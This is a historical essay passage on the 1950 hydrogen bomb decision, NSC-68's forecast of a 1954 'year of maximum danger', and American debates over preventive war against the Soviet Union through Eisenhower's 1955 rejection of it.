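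That was three years after the General Advisory Committee met, within its estimate of five years but several months later than McMahon had hoped. But the committee and the advocates had based their better-than-even odds on a design that failed, and the program succeeded because of an idea that neither side had in 1949. Robert Serber, who spoke for Lawrence at the committee's October meeting, was already convinced that the weapon as designed would never work, and he was relieved that nobody asked him to discuss it.

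The new design also changed Oppenheimer's mind about the technical case. At a government hearing on his security clearance in 1954, he testified that the 1949 program had been "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, but that the 1951 program was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue with it on technical grounds.

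## NSC-68 and rearmament against a date

When Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, he also ordered the general policy review that Acheson had added for Lilienthal. He told the secretaries of state and defense to reexamine the country's objectives and strategic plans, now that the Soviets could probably make fission bombs and might be able to make hydrogen bombs. The result was NSC-68, a National Security Council paper of about seventy pages. NSC-68 concluded that the Soviets might be able to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack within four or five years, and that the United States had to rearm before then.

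### Who wrote it, and for whom

The State Department's Policy Planning Staff did most of the work on NSC-68. Its director, Paul Nitze, was a former Wall Street banker who had taken over from Kennan on 1 January. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, the team he led from February to April included John Paton Davies, a China specialist, and Louis Halle, an academic. General Truman Landon of the air force represented the Joint Chiefs. Nitze also consulted Oppenheimer, Conant and Lawrence, who had just taken opposite sides in the hydrogen bomb debate. President Truman received the paper on 7 April.

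In a 1993 lecture, reprinted with the National Security Council papers, Nitze recalled that military officers at first wanted only a few more air groups, a couple of divisions and a few more ships. Louis Johnson had promised Truman to hold the military budget to $13 billion, and he saw the review as a conspiracy to break that ceiling. He ordered all contact between the State Department and the services to go through his office. At a meeting on 22 March he complained that he had learned of the draft only that morning, refused to hear its conclusions and walked out. He eventually signed it because Acheson, the three service secretaries and all the Joint Chiefs had already endorsed it.

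The drafters deliberately left out the cost. Nitze said in 1953 that they had been thinking of about $50 billion a year for the whole security effort, and that other officials would never have agreed to a paper with that figure in it. In 1993 he put his estimate for the military budget alone at about $40 billion, and explained the omission by saying that Acheson had wanted the government to settle the policy before it discussed the money. Both explanations may be true, but the earlier one is easier to believe because it is less flattering. The Vandenberg Coalition (2026), which still treats NSC-68 as a model, concludes from it that budgets should match strategy. The drafters agreed with that principle, although they got their paper approved by leaving the budget out.

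Nitze's account of the paper's intended audience also changed. Acheson later wrote that he had meant the paper to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'". Nitze disagreed in 1993, saying the drafters had only wanted to give the president a thorough and necessarily secret assessment. But in March 1950 he had told colleagues that they needed "a gospel which lends itself to preaching", and in 1953 he said that only one percent of the information in the paper had to be secret. So the paper was at least partly advocacy, and its estimates probably lean toward alarm. The historian George Herring, quoted in an online guide to the paper, wrote that NSC-68 "took a worst case view of Soviet capabilities and intentions".

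### From a stockpile forecast to a critical date

Chapter V of NSC-68 contains a CIA forecast of how many fission bombs the Soviet Union could have. The State Department, the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission had agreed with the forecast.

| Date | Forecast Soviet stockpile |
|---|---|
| Mid-1950 | 10–20 bombs |
| Mid-1951 | 25–45 |
| Mid-1952 | 45–90 |
| Mid-1953 | 70–135 |
| Mid-1954 | 200 |

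NSC-68 used the last figure to set a deadline. It assumed that about half the bombs would reach their targets, so a Soviet Union with 200 could hit the United States with 100. That many "would seriously damage this country", so the day the Soviets had 200 would be "a critical date". The paper expected this in 1954, which is usually called its "year of maximum danger".

The forecast was less certain than the deadline suggests. It gave a range for every year except 1954, the year that mattered most, and covered only the plants that American intelligence knew about or could deduce. NSC-68 acknowledged that the Soviets might have other plants, or might run into trouble with the ones they had.

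NSC-68 also had no proper estimate of Soviet accuracy, and suggested that planners might assume 40 to 60 percent. At 40 percent the Soviets would need 250 bombs to put 100 on target, and at 60 percent they would need 167. The guess about accuracy did not matter very much, because if the stockpile grew as fast as the CIA expected, the Soviets would have 167 bombs before mid-1954 and 250 after it, about a year apart.

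The assumption about targets mattered more. For 100 bombs to hit the United States, NSC-68 had to assume that the Soviets would aim all 200 at it. Yet the same chapter warned that Soviet atomic attacks could lay waste to the British Isles and destroy the vital centers of Western Europe. If half the bombs went there, the Soviets would need 400 before they could hit the United States with 100.

NSC-68's use of the Soviet stockpile to measure the threat in 1954 also depended on the Soviets having enough bombers. In 1950, American intelligence believed they had more than enough to carry their 10 to 20 atomic bombs, but the bomber force would have to keep up with a tenfold increase in bombs by 1954. The main Soviet bomber, the Tu-4, was a copy of the American B-29 and could reach most of the United States only on a one-way flight. NSC-68 also assumed that the attack would come as a surprise and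 that American air defenses would be no better than those already planned.

Chapter VIII of NSC-68 argues why the Soviets might attack. It judged that American retaliation was, for the moment, "probably adequate" to deter a deliberate attack. But if the Soviets came to believe that a surprise attack would cancel out American atomic superiority, they "might be tempted to strike swiftly and with stealth". In that case, two large arsenals might be "an incitement to war".

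This is the weakest step in the argument. A hundred bombs on American cities and factories would be catastrophic but would not necessarily stop American bombers from striking back. To do that, the Soviets would have to destroy airfields and bomb stores. NSC-68 does express concern about American bases, and it doubts that the United States could keep relying on Britain as one. But it sets the threshold at 100 bombs because of the damage to the country, and its calculation leaves out the size of the American stockpile. The figure of 200 is therefore an estimate of when the Soviets could badly hurt the United States, regardless of whether they could expect to escape retaliation.

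NSC-68 based its 1954 deadline on the threat of a surprise attack, which is a little strange because the paper did not predict a war that year. Its conclusions repeated a judgment from 1948 that Soviet leaders probably did not intend a deliberate war with the United States at that time. It also saw a continuing danger that one side would misjudge the other and stumble into war. Nitze had written much the same in February, when he thought that Moscow was taking bigger risks but was not plotting a surprise attack.

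### The four courses

NSC-68, a National Security Council paper, compares four courses of action in chapter IX: continuing current policies, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of American and allied strength.

NSC-68 rejected current policies because American strength was growing more slowly than Soviet strength. The United States could deliver a powerful atomic blow but lacked the troops to stop a small Soviet advance on the spot. Each time the Soviets took something minor, Washington would have to choose between all-out war and a protest. The allies would start to drift toward neutrality, and the Americans would then give ground a little at a time until "we discover one day that we have sacrificed positions of vital interest".

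NSC-68 argued that this would slowly lead to isolation. Some Americans wanted to choose isolation openly, by cutting the country's commitments to what its forces could defend. The paper replied that the strength a country needs depends on the strength of its rival. If the United States withdrew, the Soviets would probably take over most of Eurasia without much fighting and would then have far greater resources than the Americans. The United States would have to surrender or fight alone. The paper also said that many Americans might then favor a surprise attack on the Soviet Union out of desperation.

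This is a reasonable argument if the Soviets wanted Eurasia and could take it quickly, but the drafters' evidence on both points was poor. Nitze conceded in 1993 that some of the military estimates had been much too high. Intelligence had credited the Soviets with about 175 combat-ready divisions. Analysts later found that a third of these were at full strength, a third at half strength and a third little more than skeletons. That was the equivalent of roughly 90 full divisions, still a large army but only about half what the drafters had assumed.

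NSC-68 ruled out starting a war, mainly on the grounds that atomic bombing would not make the Soviets surrender and that a surprise attack would be morally corrosive. It called instead for a build-up, with more military spending, more aid to allies, civil defense, higher taxes and cuts to other federal programs. It also called for covert operations to stir up revolt in selected Soviet satellite states.

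The military purpose of the build-up was to postpone the critical date. If that date depended on when the Soviets thought a surprise attack would be worthwhile, the United States could delay it by making such an attack less likely to succeed. This would require better air defenses and enough conventional forces to survive the first blow and go on fighting. More atomic bombs would help, but NSC-68 did not present bombs alone as enough to change the basic problem. The hope was that the extra time would allow the Soviet system itself to change.

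NSC-68 expressed confidence that the United States could afford to rearm. The Soviet Union was spending 14 percent of an economy of about $65 billion on its military, or about $9 billion, while the United States was spending 6 percent of $255 billion, or about $15 billion. NSC-68 argued, however, that a dollar bought the Soviets considerably more fighting power because their living standards were so low. In an emergency, the United States could devote half its output to defense, foreign aid and investment, as it had in the Second World War, compared with 22 percent in 1949. NSC-68 also noted that American consumers had become about a fifth better off between 1939 and 1944, even as the government took a much larger share of output.

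The list leaves out a moderate build-up, which is roughly what the generals had first wanted. NSC-68 dismisses "half-measures" in one sentence because they would be too weak to prevent a war and "may actually invite" one. That may have been right, but it gives no evidence for this. It is more candid about the risks of its own plan, acknowledging that deciding to rearm might itself raise the chance of war and that this risk would grow the longer the country waited.

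### What negotiation was for

NSC-68 treated negotiation as "a means of gaining support for a program of building strength", not as one of the four courses. Negotiation was also meant to record whatever the Soviets conceded as American strength grew, and to reduce the risk of war in the meantime.

NSC-68 argued that, for some time, an offer to negotiate a general settlement "could be only a tactic". It held that people in the United States and allied countries would not pay for rearmament unless their governments seemed willing to talk, so Washington needed to offer terms that ordinary people would consider fair, including effective United Nations control of all armaments. NSC-68 expected the Soviets to refuse, because they could not accept such terms without changing their whole system. The public would then see who was to blame and support the build-up.

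A Soviet acceptance would have been awkward, because NSC-68 held that an agreement on atomic weapons alone would weaken the United States more than the Soviet Union, which could then attack Western Europe with its larger army. So for the time being it called for insisting on simultaneous limits on conventional forces, and perhaps also on peace treaties and Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe. NSC-68 considered it unlikely that the Soviets would agree to effective control of both atomic and conventional weapons but change nothing else. If they did, the United States "would have to consider very carefully" whether to accept.

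NSC-68 favored waiting to negotiate because an agreement made in 1950 would reflect that year's balance of power, which it considered bad and getting worse. Nitze recalled that years of fruitless talks with the Soviets had also convinced him and his colleagues that it was pointless to negotiate from weakness. But the paper's ultimate aim was an enforceable settlement, and chapter VI warned that a "diplomatic freeze" was already under way and that such freezes tended to defeat the purposes of containment, the policy of checking Soviet expansion.

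But chapter VIII makes a good argument for negotiating early. The more fissionable material the Soviets made, the more they could hide from inspectors, so "the earlier an agreement is consummated the greater the security it would offer". The drafters therefore knew that waiting for a stronger bargaining position would make atomic weapons harder to control. They accepted this because they did not believe Moscow would sign a worthwhile agreement in 1950.

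### Kennan, Bohlen and the budget

Charles Bohlen, another of the State Department's experts on the Soviet Union, thought the early drafts exaggerated Soviet ambitions. He believed Soviet leaders cared most about keeping power at home, then about controlling their satellites, and only after that about spreading communism. Kennan agreed. Nitze later said he had changed the text to bring it closer to their view but had never satisfied them.

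Nitze accepted Bohlen's ranking of Soviet aims but kept his own conclusion. The final text, excerpted in Teaching American History's *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security (NSC 68)*, lists the Soviet leaders' aims in Bohlen's order, with power at home first and the satellites second. It then adds that the leaders believed keeping this power "requires the dynamic extension of their authority". If they had to expand to be safe at home, it hardly mattered that they cared more about safety.

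Kennan also doubted that the Soviet bomb had changed much. In February 1950, while Nitze's team was writing, he argued that it "adds no new fundamental element to the picture" and that its arrival a year or two early had no fundamental significance, according to Fordham's *Domestic Politics, International Pressure, and Policy Change* (1997). Northern Virginia Community College's *Notes on NSC-68*, a weak source because it quotes Wikipedia here, adds that he thought Stalin was afraid of overextending Russian power. On this account, Kennan did not want anyone to write such a paper because it would make American policy too rigid and militaristic.

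One of Nitze's two main replies was that the paper did not really depart from Kennan's policy, since it reaffirmed the aims of NSC 20/4, a 1948 paper that Kennan had masterminded. This is fair about the aims, but the means were very different. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* describes the result as "a far more militarized and aggressive version of containment than Kennan had envisioned". Nitze himself said that NSC-68 called for a much greater effort and more reliance on military strength, whereas earlier policy had depended mainly on economic aid.

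Nitze also replied that the drafters thought Soviet leaders sincerely believed communism would triumph everywhere and considered it their duty to help, which left little room for compromise. In 1993 he acknowledged that others had thought this judgment wrong, and he left it to historians to weigh the evidence.

Nitze had once been fairly close to Kennan on the first use of atomic weapons. On 17 January he had advised Acheson to begin the review with a presumption in favor of using them only in retaliation. In April, NSC-68 recommended against announcing such a policy. It argued that American conventional forces were so weak that the Soviets would take the announcement as an admission of weakness and the allies would think the United States was abandoning them. It still favored making the country less dependent on atomic weapons, which was one reason for building up its other forces.

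Bohlen made a case for Western rearmament in a later memorandum, *The Bases of Soviet Action*. He called estimates of Soviet intentions "highly speculative" and relied on undisputed facts, such as that the Soviet Union was a heavily armed totalitarian state. This argument seems sturdier than Nitze's because it does not depend on a date or on guessing what Stalin wanted.

Budget officials objected that the country could not safely spend so much. Frank Pace, the director of the Bureau of the Budget, had been pressing for a smaller military budget since July 1949. In September, Edwin Nourse, chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, told the National Security Council that large deficits in good times were "no less a risk than our diplomatic or military risks". Nitze took the question to Leon Keyserling, who was acting chairman of the economic council by 1950. Keyserling would have preferred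 to spend the money on other things, but he agreed that the economy could sustain a $40 billion defense budget if the government raised taxes and controlled scarce materials. The administration ended up borrowing much of the money. Nitze thought this caused lasting inflation, so his own account partly supports the budget officials' objection.

### What became of 1954

The danger date moved almost at once. After China entered the Korean War in late 1950, the secretary of defense and the Joint Chiefs decided to speed up the build-up by two years. Later planners stopped using a date. One document in the State Department's published records called for readiness against an attack "at any time over an indefinite future" and set a steady level of arms production through 1953 and 1954. If nobody knows when an attack will come, a country that arms for a particular year may have aging weapons afterwards.

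The stockpile forecast was probably too high for the early years. The CIA expected 25 to 45 Soviet bombs by mid-1951 and 45 to 90 a year later, but according to Burr's account of the declassified record, the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951. The two counts are slightly different, since the CIA was estimating what Soviet plants could produce, but only deliverable bombs could be used in a surprise attack.

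Later American estimates were no more precise. The CIA's *NIE 65*, from 1953, projected between 335 and 1,000 Soviet atomic weapons by mid-1957. American intelligence could evidently underestimate Soviet progress as well as overestimate it, since *NIE 65* also reported no evidence that the Soviets were developing thermonuclear weapons, not long before the Soviet Union announced a thermonuclear explosion.

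By the end of 1954, American officials believed that the Soviets could do what NSC-68 had warned of. That winter, the National Security Council's draft *Basic National Security Policy* said that the Soviet Union could already inflict "serious damage" on the United States. The planners now worried about a "crippling blow", which they expected the Soviets to be able to deliver within the next five years. Nitze had also raised his threshold in a draft of November 1952, in which he and a colleague, Carlton Savage, wrote that 500 or more bombs on American targets would destroy the country's ability to recover, and that the Soviets would have enough in a few years. They did not explain where the estimate came from.

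The Soviets did not attack in 1954, but this does not refute NSC-68, which had warned only of what might happen "on a continuation of our present programs", and the United States had since rearmed. The better evidence against it is how officials explained the Soviet leaders' caution. A policy paper written after Stalin's death, which Alpha History reproduces, judged a deliberate Soviet general war unlikely through mid-1955. It cited America's ability to retaliate and the doubtful prospects of a Soviet victory, but also the change of leadership in Moscow and unrest in the satellites, neither of which had anything to do with how many bombs either country had.

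In 1993 Nitze insisted that he had never expected a war in 1954. He described it as the year when the Soviets would be able to do enough damage "to deter us from initiating the intercontinental use of nuclear weapons". Chapter VIII of NSC-68 described a different danger, that the Soviets might be tempted to strike first. Nitze's later explanation is more plausible, because it requires only that an American president would hesitate to start an atomic war over Western Europe if American cities might be destroyed in return. NSC-68 touched on this problem in 1950 when it discussed having to choose between all-out war and doing nothing, but it did not use the problem to set the date.

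Strategists use the term "window of vulnerability" for a period like this, when a rival will be able to strike successfully unless the other side acts first or rearms. Nitze kept warning of such windows for decades. He drafted the Gaither Report of 1957, which urged President Eisenhower to act drastically against the danger of a Soviet nuclear attack. In the 1970s, as *America's Cold Warrior* recounts, he described a Soviet strike that destroyed America's land-based nuclear forces but spared its cities. The president could still order submarines to destroy Soviet cities, but he might surrender instead, because the Soviets would have kept enough missiles in reserve to destroy American cities in return. This scenario included a reason the Americans might not retaliate, which the calculation of 1950 had lacked.

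## The case for war while the lead lasted

NSC-68, a National Security Council paper, listed war among its four courses because some Americans thought the United States should attack the Soviet Union soon, while America still had far more atomic bombs, instead of rearming and waiting. The paper rejected this but took it seriously. Some advocates claimed that free countries would never mobilize properly until a war had started, and NSC-68 called this "a powerful argument in the light of history".

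### The argument and what it assumes

The argument is that conflict with the rival is likely sooner or later and the balance of power is moving in the rival's favor, so that a war now would do the country less harm than a war later, and the country should start it now. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a University of Maryland report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, describes the choice as one between a war that a country wins now and a war that it loses later.

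The conclusion follows only if war is likely anyway, if nothing short of war can stop the decline, and if the attack would succeed. If war is not likely, the country is choosing a certain war over one that might never happen. If it can stop the decline by rearming or other means, it has no need to attack. And if the attack fails, the country will have fought one war and may have to fight a stronger enemy later.

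The likelihood of war is the hardest of these to judge. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, points out that a preventive attack depends on predicting what an enemy will want and be able to do years later, which is much harder than finding out what it has today. In 1950 analysts could try to count Soviet bombs and factories, but they had no comparable way to learn what Stalin or his successors would decide in 1955.

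### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a war now would do 30 units of damage to the United States, and a war in ten years, against a fully armed Soviet Union, would do 100. If the United States attacks now, it suffers 30 units for certain. If it waits, its expected damage is 100 units multiplied by the chance that war comes anyway.

| Chance of war if the United States waits | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of attacking now | Cheaper course |
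|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 30 | Attack |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | Attack |
| 30% | 30 | 30 | No difference |
| 10% | 10 | 30 | Wait |

Let *w* be the chance of a later war, *N* the harm from a war now and *F* the harm from a later war. Attacking now causes less expected harm when *w* is greater than *N*/*F*, which here is 30 percent. Two generals who agree on every military fact could still reach opposite conclusions if one thinks the chance of a later war is 50 percent and the other thinks it is 10 percent.

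The other two premises change the threshold. If rearmament would cut the losses in a later war from 100 to 50, attacking would make sense only if the chance of that war were above 60 percent. Or suppose the attack has only a 60 percent chance of working, and failure would leave the United States in a long war with losses of 80. The expected loss from attacking is then 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 80, or 50, and the threshold is 50 percent. If both changes apply, the expected loss from attacking now equals the loss from a later war, so attacking only breaks even when war is certain.

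The example counts only American losses. Anyone who also counts Soviet civilian deaths will want to be much more certain that war is coming before supporting an attack, since the attack is sure to cause such deaths and waiting may not.

### Talk of war during the monopoly

Much of the open advocacy came before the Soviet test. In early 1946 a reporter asked General Henry Arnold, commander of the Army Air Forces, how the country could defend itself once the Soviets had atomic bombs. According to RAND, he answered that the only way was to "hit it before it starts". That January General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote to Congress that either the world must reach an enforceable agreement outlawing atomic weapons or the United States and its allies must have "exclusive supremacy" in them.

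Outside the military, the best-known figures are the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill, who was then leading the opposition in Britain. RAND distinguishes between the two, who are often grouped together. It counts Churchill, along with William Bullitt, a former American ambassador to Moscow, among the most hawkish advocates of preventive war. Russell belonged to a group that wanted to use the monopoly to force Moscow to accept international control of atomic weapons. This group often concluded that if the attempt led to war, it was better to fight before the Soviets had atomic weapons. Their proposal was somewhat different because it gave the Soviets a way to avoid war. But such a threat works only if the country making it is willing to fight, so Russell's position still relied on most of the same premises.

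Some officers reached the same conclusion in classified papers. In June 1948, students at the Air War College in Alabama decided that attacking the Soviet Union with weapons of mass destruction before it had its own appeared to be "the only ultimate means of attaining security". *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a memo from the same year in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie argued for a preventive war fought largely with atomic bombs.

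The idea also reached President Truman. A board of scientists and officers that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini reported in December 1947 that "offensive measures" would be the only generally effective defense. The board wanted the country to revise its traditional definition of aggression so that American forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. Gentile recounts that the Joint Chiefs bracketed these paragraphs so that Truman would consider them carefully. They noted that the change was a political decision for him, but they did not argue against it. In his covering letter, Defense Secretary James Forrestal discussed legislation that would redefine aggression and make it the president's duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic retaliation to prevent an atomic attack. Gentile thinks Forrestal used the word "retaliation," even though the United States would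 be striking first, to avoid fully endorsing preventive war.

Prominent civilians replied in public. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary until September 1946, called talk of preventive war "not only immoral, but stupid". Henry Stimson, who had been secretary of war when the United States bombed Hiroshima, called it "worse than nonsense". RAND concludes that the advocates were never more than a small minority. It also finds no evidence for some historians' claim that Forrestal and the heads of the air force urged Truman to start a preventive war during the Berlin blockade of 1948.

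### From the Soviet test to Korea

RAND found no evidence that calls for preventive war increased immediately after the Soviet test. The argument for striking while the lead lasted implied that they should have increased in September 1949, when the Soviets had a bomb but not yet an arsenal and the American lead was visibly shrinking. One possible reason they did not is that many advocates had wanted to strike before the Soviets had any bombs, and the test made that impossible.

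The idea of preventive war persisted. Senator John McClellan of Arkansas supported it before the fighting began in Korea. On 13 June 1950 Dean Acheson told an audience in Dallas that "all responsible men must agree" that such a war was unthinkable. He probably said this because some people were proposing it.

Twelve days later North Korea invaded the South. American officials thought Moscow was behind the invasion, and the government again considered war with the Soviet Union. In July they discussed with the British whether to attack the Soviet Union if China joined the war, but dropped the idea when the British would not support it. After Chinese troops entered Korea, Walter Bedell Smith, the director of the CIA, asked the National Security Council how far the United States would let itself be pushed before it attacked "the problem at its heart, namely Moscow". In January 1951 a Joint Chiefs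 paper called it "militarily foolhardy" to fight a land war against China while leaving the Soviet Union alone.

The Korean War seems to have done more than the Soviet bomb to make officials talk this way. It gave them a reason to believe the first premise, that a war with the Soviet Union was coming or had already started.

### Matthews and Anderson, August and September 1950

On 25 August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews told a large crowd at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should be willing to pay any price for a peaceful world, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". He admitted that starting a war of aggression would be a new role for a true democracy, but said it would earn Americans the proud title of "the first aggressors for peace".

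Matthews was a member of the administration, and some people wondered whether he had spoken for someone else. *Preventive Attack in the 1990s?* (Prebeck, 1993), a thesis by an air force major, quotes Hanson Baldwin of the *New York Times*, who wrote on 1 September that the speech was "clearly a trial balloon". Baldwin said that Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, had been selling the same doctrine in private conversations around Washington. Another columnist, Marquis Childs, had reported much the same thing in the *Washington Post* the day before. These reports suggest that Matthews was not the only senior official at the Pentagon who thought this way, though they don't prove that Johnson prompted the speech.

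Truman called Matthews himself and reprimanded him, but Matthews kept his job. General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, did not.

Anderson had been making a version of the argument since 1945. He was the main author of an official report on the air war against Japan, which argued that an enemy commits an act of war when it "builds a military force intended for our eventual destruction". By this definition, attacking that force before the enemy can use it is self-defense, and there is no need to ask whether war is likely because it has already begun. The same definition would have entitled the Soviet Union to attack the United States.

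On 30 August Allen Rankin, a columnist for the *Montgomery Advertiser*, came to Anderson's quarters with an article by another columnist, Drew Pearson, that was due to appear the next day. It accused Anderson of indoctrinating his students with the idea of an immediate attack. Anderson refused to respond on the record, but he invited Rankin in for what he thought was a private talk. On 1 September the *Advertiser* printed his remarks on its front page. "Give me the order to do it," he had said, and "I can break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". He added that when he went up to Christ, he thought he could explain that he "had saved civilization".

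The air force removed Anderson the same day. Whether Pearson's charge was fair depends on what counts as preventive war. Prebeck found no recorded lecture in which Anderson discussed preventive war, while Gentile writes that Anderson often lectured that the only defense was to destroy the source of the enemy's airpower first. Both can be right, since Anderson denied that his proposal was preventive war.

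That evening Truman said in a broadcast on Korea that Americans did "not believe in aggression or in preventive war". He also warned that the fighting could become a general war if communist leaders drew in other armies. He was trying to keep the Korean War limited, and officials who talked of bombing Russia made that harder.

Prebeck suggests that some of this talk was deliberate, and that military leaders knew the United States could not carry out a preventive war but hoped to make Moscow more cautious by discussing one in public. This is hard to believe given how quickly the administration punished Anderson. It would have had little reason to remove him if it had wanted Moscow to worry.

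Advocates kept making the case in private. In January 1951 Stuart Symington, air force secretary until 1950, proposed that Truman withdraw from Korea, fight China by air and sea, and use atomic bombs on the Soviet Union if it joined in. Truman wrote back that the proposal was as "big a lot of Top Secret malarky as I've ever read".

### Why Truman's government said no

NSC-68 argued against war, first because it was doubtful that atomic bombing would make the Soviets surrender. A study for the Joint Chiefs had found the year before that the bombing might even strengthen the Soviet people's will to fight.

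Western Europe would probably have suffered badly in such a war. NSC 68 judged that after an American attack the Soviets could still take over most or all of Eurasia with their remaining forces, leading to a long war that would destroy Europe's free institutions and much of its ability to recover. The European allies could see this too, and as both arsenals grew, American officials worried that fear of being caught in a war between the two powers would push the allies toward neutrality. Since the United States relied on overseas bases to reach many Soviet targets, losing the allies would also have made an attack much harder.

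Even victory looked unattractive. The drafters expected many people, especially in Western Europe, to doubt that the war had been just or that the United States had really tried to make peace first, and they thought these doubts would make it hard to build a stable international order afterwards. Forrestal had put the point more practically when he said that conquering the Russians was one thing and "finding out what to do with them afterward" was another. According to RAND, none of the advocates had an answer. They compared the casualties of a war now with those of a later one and left out the occupation, the alliances and the effect on the United States itself.

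The moral objection was that Americans would have killed millions of people who had not attacked them. NSC-68 said only that a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans". Truman objected in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

The polls support the claim that most Americans opposed preventive war. In July 1950, just after the invasion of South Korea, 14 percent told Gallup that the United States should declare war on the Soviet Union. In 1954 Gallup asked whether the country should go to war while it still had the advantage in atomic and hydrogen bombs, and about 13 percent agreed. More Americans favored the first use of atomic weapons, about 70 percent in August 1949 and 66 percent in February 1951. Prebeck infers from these figures that Americans supported preventive war around 1950 and later turned against it, but a person can want their country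 to use atomic bombs first in a war without wanting it to start the war.

NSC-68 also proposed to postpone the danger date by rearming, which challenged the premise that only war could stop the decline. It could therefore accept the most alarming part of the case for war and still reject the conclusion.

NSC 68 did leave room for preemption. It ruled out an attack unless it was a response to a blow that was "on its way or about to be delivered", and in that case it called for American forces to be ready to hit first if possible. The exception was narrow as written, but how broadly it applied in practice would have depended on how good American intelligence was and how frightened the president was when he read it.

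### Eisenhower's reviews of 1953 and 1954

The idea of attacking while the lead lasted received its most serious hearing after Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, even though the Soviets' growing arsenal should have made it easier to dismiss. RAND cites an estimate that the United States had about 1,000 atomic bombs by that summer, and the estimate for the Soviets the year before was about 50. An attack was more practical than it had been during the monopoly, and it was clear that the Soviets would eventually have enough bombs to make one suicidal.

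In May 1953 Vice President Richard Nixon told the National Security Council that it should consider Korea in light of the day when the Soviets could deal the United States "a critical blow". Eisenhower agreed, and said he was setting up Project Solarium, a policy exercise, with that problem in mind. Three teams each argued for a different strategy. The first defended containment, and the second wanted to draw a line and threaten massive retaliation if the Soviets crossed it. The third proposed rolling back Soviet power and concluded that "time has been working against us". It was willing to risk a general war but did not want the United States to start one.

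The project's steering committee had suggested a fourth option of giving Moscow two years to come to terms or face the prospect of general war. Eisenhower's senior foreign policy advisers rejected it outright, and no team worked on it.

The Soviet thermonuclear explosion of August 1953 made the discussion more urgent. That month General Nathan Twining, the air force chief of staff, briefed the Joint Chiefs on a study called "The Coming National Crisis". It warned that the United States would soon be in a "militarily unmanageable" position and had to decide before then whether to trust its future to "a small group of proven barbarians" in Moscow or prepare for decisions that might involve general war.

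On 8 September Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, making an argument the generals had mostly neglected. To deter the Soviets, the United States would have to be ready at every moment to do them more damage than they could do in return. If this went on indefinitely, he thought, the cost would drive the country either to war or to "some dictatorial form of government". Americans might then have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them "to initiate war at the most propitious moment we could designate".

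Eisenhower was adding the burden of armed peace to the calculation. In the worked example, a country loses nothing by waiting if war never comes. If decades of armed peace would instead mean a loss of 10 units, attacking now has the lower expected loss when the chance of war is above about 22 percent, rather than 30 percent. The more a country believes that permanent readiness will ruin it, the less sure it has to be that war is coming before attacking seems better than waiting.

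Eisenhower returned to the question at least twice. When Churchill, by then prime minister again, suggested in December 1953 that the allies might act before Moscow had as many bombs as the Americans, Eisenhower replied that logically the idea perhaps ought to be considered. In June 1954, after Dulles warned the National Security Council that the alliances might break up, Eisenhower asked whether the United States should "now get ready to fight the Soviet Union". He said he had raised this at earlier meetings, and never facetiously.

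A month earlier, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs had briefed Eisenhower on a paper that recommended considering "deliberately precipitating war with the USSR in the near future", before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States. He did not commit himself. General Matthew Ridgway, the army chief of staff, denounced the idea as contrary to every principle on which the nation had been founded.

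The Eisenhower administration formally rejected preventive war that winter. A draft policy paper by the National Security Council (1954) stated that the United States and its allies "must reject the concept of preventive war". The final version, NSC 5501, used nearly the same words, and Eisenhower approved it on 6 January 1955. A later National Security Council report extended the rejection to a war against communist China.

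In 1950, NSC-68 had hoped that rearmament would put off the dangerous moment. By December 1954, the National Security Council planners saw no way to stop the growth of Soviet nuclear power except by an agreement or "large-scale military action", and they had more or less accepted the decline of the American advantage. But they thought the Soviets were unlikely to start a war deliberately within five years, provided that the United States stayed strong and determined. They reasoned that being able to cripple the United States would not tempt the Soviets to attack unless they also thought they could destroy or neutralize its ability to retaliate.

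Another reason, given in a bracketed passage in the draft, was that Soviet leaders might feel forced to start a war themselves if they decided that the United States was bent on one. The worked example treats the chance of a later war as fixed, but preparing an attack, or even discussing one openly, could raise it.

Like Truman, Eisenhower kept the option of preemption. In January 1954 he told congressional leaders that if the Soviets seemed about to strike, he would act very quickly and might not wait for Congress.

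### How serious was the option?

Historians disagree about how to interpret this evidence. Marc Trachtenberg argued in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that preventive thinking was widespread in the American government, and RAND takes much of its evidence on the Korean War and the Eisenhower years from his work. Gentile reaches a similar conclusion about the military, arguing that planners before 1950 focused more on winning a total war than on deterring one, and that striking first was consistent with their beliefs about airpower.

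RAND uses much of the same evidence but finds it less alarming. It concludes that Eisenhower gave the idea "at least passing thought" and almost certainly never came close to adopting it. The second judgment seems right, since there is no sign that he ever ordered preparations for such a war. But "passing thought" is too weak a description of an idea that he put in writing to his secretary of state and raised repeatedly with his advisers.

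Part of the disagreement is over what counts as preventive war. Senator Paul Douglas appears on lists of advocates, but in December 1950 he recommended striking the Soviet Union if there was new communist aggression. Symington's memo made the atomic bombing of Russia depend on Moscow joining the war. The Bikini board was worried about surprise attack, and much of what it wanted was closer to preemption. The idea was widespread if all these count as preventive war. The group of advocates is much smaller if the term covers only attacks on an enemy who was not about to attack and had done nothing new, although it still includes Matthews, Anderson and the study group of 1954.

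Scholars have also asked why the United States never acted on the idea. Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel examined the question up to 1955 in *War for Peace* (1990), and George Quester returned to it in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000). Scott Silverstone, in *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007), attributes the restraint mainly to a widely shared belief that starting such a war was plain aggression. The Office of Net Assessment report also lists moral aversion as probably the most important reason. It adds that George Kennan had persuaded people that Stalin was much less of an adventurer than Hitler, which made a later war seem less likely. Prebeck puts more weight on the military's inability to carry out such a war.

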